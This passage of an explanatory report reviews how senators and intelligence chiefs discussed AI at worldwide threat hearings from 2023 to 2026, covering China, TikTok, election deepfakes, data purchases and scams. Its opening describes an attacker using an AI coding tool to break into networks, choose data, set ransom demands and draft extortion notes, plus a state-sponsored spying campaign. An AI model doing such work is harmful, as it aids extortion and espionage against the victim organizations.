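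Gabbard did not identify the tool or the attackers, but her description closely matches a case that Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, made public that month in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025). Anthropic reported that a cybercriminal had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organizations, and it listed the same kinds of victims as Gabbard did. The attacker threatened to publish the stolen data, rather than locking the victims' files, and demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000.

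The AI helped the attacker break into networks and choose which data to take. It also analyzed the victims' finances to suggest how much to demand, and it drafted the ransom notes. This work would normally take several people with different skills. Anthropic banned the accounts involved and built new tools to detect similar activity.

Defense One called the operation "China-run" in its account of Gabbard's testimony. She did not say that in either version of her statement, and Anthropic described the attacker as a criminal without naming a country. The most likely explanation is that Defense One confused the case with a separate campaign, which Anthropic detected in September 2025 and disclosed in November. Anthropic said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code in that campaign to spy on companies and government agencies. On the available evidence, the case Gabbard cited was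 an ordinary crime, extortion for money.

If the match is right, the only real incident of AI-assisted hacking in the four years of opening statements came from a public report that Anthropic had released seven months before the hearing. It is still a reasonable example, because Anthropic could see what the attacker typed and what the model did in response, which an intelligence agency watching the victims' networks might never learn. But Anthropic was reporting on misuse of its own product and its own success in stopping it, and outsiders could not examine the full record.

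The cyber section might also have included a case from the same Anthropic report, in which North Korean workers used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at American technology companies, earning money for their government. ODNI describes this scheme in the 2026 assessment, including the workers' false credentials, but doesn't mention AI. ODNI also writes that ransomware groups are "shifting to faster, high-volume attacks", but doesn't discuss whether AI is helping them.

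## What senators asked about AI and how the intelligence chiefs answered

Few senators asked about AI at the hearings. In 2023, Warner was the only one of 15 questioners to mention it, in a list with other technologies. Of the 16 questioners in 2024, Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, asked directly about AI. Rubio and King asked about the algorithm behind the video app TikTok. In 2026, Lankford was the only one of 13 questioners to ask about AI.

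### Competition with China

In his first question in 2023, Warner asked all five agency heads whether national security now had to include who leads in technologies such as AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. He said it had taken years to convince people that the Chinese telecom company Huawei was a security threat, and asked how to make the wider case about technology to the public and to business.

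All five agreed with him, according to the hearing record published by the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, but none mentioned AI in their replies. Burns, who gave the fullest answer, called technology the main arena of competition with China and listed changes at the CIA, including its first chief technology officer and a fellowship program for people from the private sector.

The question was easy to agree with and required no facts about China's progress. But five agency heads went on record as sharing Warner's view, and he immediately argued that the agencies might have to shift some of their resources.

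Later in the hearing, Senator Bob Casey, a Pennsylvania Democrat who wanted the government to review American investment in China, asked Haines which industries worried her most on national security grounds alone. She named semiconductors, AI, advanced computing, quantum computing, biotechnology and biomanufacturing. She also said that if an American company opens an office or plant in China, Chinese law lets the government obtain information held there, which can then help Chinese competitors. Five months later, President Biden ordered restrictions on American investment in Chinese semiconductors, quantum technology and AI.

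Senator Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, asked how far China had advanced in manufacturing and automation, and what would happen militarily if the United States fell behind. Berrier replied that China was advancing very rapidly in space, cyber, air defense, ground combat and other military areas. He didn't say how much of that progress involved automation or AI.

Wray made the most practical remark about AI that year when Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked him whether the Department of Homeland Security needed its own intelligence office. Wray turned to the FBI's difficulty in handling its own data. He said a single mass-shooting investigation had brought in more data than the Library of Congress holds, and that the bureau needed AI or human analysts to find the important leads quickly.

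### TikTok's algorithm

TikTok uses machine learning to choose videos, predicting what each person will watch based on what they have watched before. ByteDance, a Chinese company, owned the app at the time of the 2023 and 2024 hearings.

In 2023 Rubio asked Wray whether China's government could use TikTok to control data on millions of people, control the software on their devices, and spread arguments that would divide Americans. Wray answered yes each time and added that the FBI might not see many outward signs if China spread such arguments.

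Wray brought up AI when Senator Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, asked him to explain the danger to ordinary people. Wray said the Chinese government was "gobbling up" data and using AI and supercomputers to choose targets for spying and theft. He cited the hack of Equifax, a credit bureau, in which he said China had stolen personal information on half the US population. Software could search those records, which are too many for people to read, for targets such as government employees who are deep in debt.

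By 2024 Rubio had made AI the center of his case. He said in his opening remarks that ByteDance owned one of the world's best AI algorithms, which "knows you better than you know yourself". He then asked Wray whether Chinese law would force ByteDance to hand over users' data, promote or bury a candidate, or show Americans videos that set them against each other. Wray answered each time, "That's my understanding." He again warned that such operations would be extremely hard to detect.

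King then asked whether the problem would be on this scale if an American, Belgian or British company owned TikTok. Wray agreed that it would not.

Rubio and Wray established what Beijing could make ByteDance do, but neither offered a case in which it had done so. Wray warned that such interference would be hard to detect, which makes the lack of a case less reassuring but also makes the accusation hard to test. Rubio overstated one technical point when he said the algorithm could work only if ByteDance had access to the data, because a company can install a trained model on servers that someone else controls. Wray agreed with Rubio but based his own, stronger argument on the Chinese Communist Party's power over ByteDance.

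In 2023 Lankford warned that TikTok was only the "big dog" among Chinese apps that send information back to China. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban. Lankford's warning would also cover Chinese chatbots, which collect whatever people type into them, but at the 2026 hearing no senator asked about those and nobody mentioned TikTok.

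### Elections and biological weapons in 2024

In his 2024 opening remarks, Warner asked the witnesses how ready their agencies were for AI. He also warned that a case before the Supreme Court had discouraged agencies and social media companies from sharing information about foreign influence. His later questions were about surveillance law and the government's purchases of personal data, not AI.

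Senator Gillibrand asked about AI more than two-thirds of the way through the list of questioners. She cited research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that leading AI image generators produced election disinformation in 41 percent of tests. She then asked the whole panel whether they had seen foreign adversaries intending to use generative AI to deceive American voters, and how the public would be told about fake content.

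The official transcript, from the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, has all six replies:

| Witness | Reply |
|---|---|
| Wray (FBI) | Adversaries were looking hard at AI, but he was "not sure that I could say" they had used it to target voters |
| Burns (CIA) | Al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen had made AI videos to inspire attacks by individuals |
| Haines (DNI) | Russia had used AI against Ukraine, including a 2022 deepfake of President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms |
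| Haugh (NSA) | The NSA had set up an AI Security Center to warn American developers of threats to their models |
| Holmgren (State Department) | Generative AI would let groups with fewer resources try to interfere in elections |
| Kruse (DIA) | Nothing to add, apart from the relevance of counterintelligence |

Only Wray addressed whether foreign adversaries had already used AI on American voters, and his wording leaves it unclear whether he lacked evidence or could not discuss it in public. Burns and Haines gave examples of real uses of AI, but one concerned terrorist recruitment and the other a foreign war two years earlier.

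None of the six explained how the public would be warned, which Gillibrand pointed out "for the record". Warner mentioned that 20 technology companies had voluntarily promised at a security conference in Munich to label or remove AI-generated election fakes. He also said the committee would soon hold public hearings on the subject, and a hearing on election threats followed in May.

Rounds spoke next and first asked about Chinese purchases of farmland. He then raised the fear that China and Russia could use AI to develop biological weapons, the most serious danger any senator connected with AI at these hearings. He cited pages 30 to 33 of the assessment, but ODNI had not connected AI with biological weapons there, so the public would have learned something new from an answer.

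Wray offered to answer Rounds first and suggested that others might speak from a military perspective, but none did. Wray's own answer was about protecting American AI from theft. He said China's hacking program was bigger than those of all other major nations combined, and that stolen American AI would make it far more powerful. He also argued that better AI was often the best defense against AI, for example in detecting deepfakes. Rounds then read out a passage on Russian, Chinese, Iranian and North Korean pathogens and thanked the witnesses.

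### Purchased data and scams in 2026

Two years later Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, brought up AI while questioning Patel about privacy. Data brokers sell information that phone apps and advertisers collect, which can include where people have been. In 2023 Wray had told Wyden that, to his knowledge, the FBI was not then buying location data derived from internet advertising. Wyden asked Patel if that was still true. Patel replied that the FBI buys "commercially available information" within the law and that this had produced valuable intelligence.

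Wyden took that as a yes. He called buying location data without a warrant "an outrageous end run around the Fourth Amendment" and said it was especially dangerous now that AI can comb through huge amounts of private information. Patel did not respond to the point about AI, which Wyden had not phrased as a question.

Cotton replied to Wyden's wider point by arguing that if anyone can buy the data, the FBI should be able to buy it too and use it to find child molesters or cartel leaders. He compared this to police searching trash left at the curb, which the Supreme Court allows.

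Haines had already described the weakness in that comparison. In 2024 she told Warner that data which seems harmless piece by piece can raise serious privacy problems once someone combines it and analyzes it with AI. A single record of a phone near a clinic reveals little, but a year of records can show where its owner sleeps, works and worships, and AI makes it easy to work that out for millions of people. Cotton's argument applies much better to the single record than to the year of them. But Haines said that requiring a warrant would stop the agencies from buying things like commercial data on cyber threats, and that they had instead adopted their own rules for handling sensitive data.

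Lankford asked Patel how the government could confront fraud. He said Oklahomans worried more about international scammers than about missiles, and that AI had "accelerated this dramatically". He said the FBI had put losses to scammers at almost $17 billion in 2024 and some estimates ran as high as $50 billion, but he did not say how much of the losses involved AI. He also said OpenAI had noted a scheme in which online ads offered to help scam victims and sent them to a fake FBI page.

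Patel said that the FBI had increased funding for undercover work online and moved analysts from Washington to field offices. He also said "we've created" the Internet Crime Complaint Center, although it dates from 2000. He said the bigger effort was overseas, where the FBI was working with Southeast Asian governments to close the compounds that house many scam operations. According to Patel, the Chinese Communist Party backs the compounds' construction.

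He mentioned AI directly only once, when he promised to shut down "the capability of AI to interfere", and he did not explain how. Closing compounds should hurt gangs that need hundreds of people in one place to write messages and make calls, but it will do less against gangs that use AI for that work, because they need fewer people and can move more easily. Lankford called the overseas work "very helpful" and then changed the subject to drug trafficking.

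Ratcliffe brought up AI without being asked. Cotton had invited him to describe the CIA's part in the operations against Venezuela and Iran, and Ratcliffe added a list of the agency's other successes. He said foreign intelligence collection was up 25 percent overall, had doubled on China, and was up 45 percent "in areas like tech and AI".

That figure suggests the CIA is paying more attention to foreign AI, which would fit Gabbard's description of AI as a defining technology. It does not show whether the CIA understands foreign AI any better, since additional reports can repeat earlier ones. Ratcliffe also gave no starting number and did not separate AI from other technology, and no senator asked him what the CIA had learned.

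### How the news crowds out AI

No senator followed up on Gabbard's judgment that China was the most capable competitor in AI, or on her call for humans to stay in control of AI. The hearing fell on the 19th day of the war with Iran, and most of the questions were about that. But no senator asked whether the war was one of the "recent conflicts" in which, according to Gabbard, AI had influenced targeting.

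Several senators who had previously drawn out answers on AI spent their time on other subjects. Rounds asked about Iran and Havana syndrome, the unexplained illnesses that some American diplomats and intelligence officers have reported. Bennet talked about Iran, and King about Iran and climate change. Rev's transcript mislabels some of Senator Mark Kelly's remarks as King's and Senator Jack Reed's as Rounds's.

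Subjects other than AI also took up much of the hearings in other years. In 2023, senators spent much of the hearing on the origins of COVID-19 and the classified documents found at the homes or offices of Trump, Biden and Mike Pence. In 2024 Kelly, the last questioner, noted that most members had asked about the southern border. A Signal group chat dominated the 2025 hearing. The day before, *The Atlantic* had revealed that officials had discussed planned strikes in Yemen in the chat, which mistakenly included the magazine's editor. Gabbard and Ratcliffe had both been in the chat.

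Events in the news can also prompt senators to ask about AI. The House was about to vote on the TikTok bill when Rubio and King asked about the app in 2024, and Gillibrand's question came eight months before a presidential election. Senators mostly raised AI when it was part of a problem their voters already knew about. Chinese progress in AI research rarely makes the news as a problem of that kind.

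Concern about the use of AI to search personal data recurred in 2023, 2024 and 2026. Wray raised it about China, Haines about data that anyone can buy, and Wyden about the US government. The parties largely agreed on the Chinese threat, and Rubio's and King's questions about TikTok in 2024 supported each other. Senators disagreed more about government purchases of data, though not strictly along party lines. Wyden described his bill to restrict these purchases as bipartisan, while Warner, a fellow Democrat, worried in 2024 that some proposals would limit American law enforcement but not foreign buyers.

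### Whether the closed session makes up for it

Committee members can ask about AI in private. Cotton noted in 2026 that the committee hears from each agency head several times a year in classified settings. A senator who wants to know how good China's military AI is will probably learn more there, because witnesses can discuss the evidence. In 2024, Senator James Risch, an Idaho Republican, saved all his questions for the closed session because they touched on classified matters.

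In the 2023, 2024 and 2026 transcripts, witnesses often put off questions about Iran, Russia and surveillance until the closed session, but they never put off a question about AI. They answered in public, sometimes by talking about a different subject, and the senators moved on. Secrecy therefore does not explain why the answers on AI were thin. Rounds could have pressed his question about biological weapons in private that afternoon, but if he did, the public cannot know what he learned.

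Some questions also need a public answer. Gillibrand wanted to know how Americans would hear about a foreign deepfake, and an answer given to 17 senators in a closed session would not have reached voters. The other 83 senators also vote on AI laws, but they do not attend that session. Members can also get answers on the record by submitting written questions, but in 2026 Cotton gave them only until the end of Friday, two days after the hearing, to do so.
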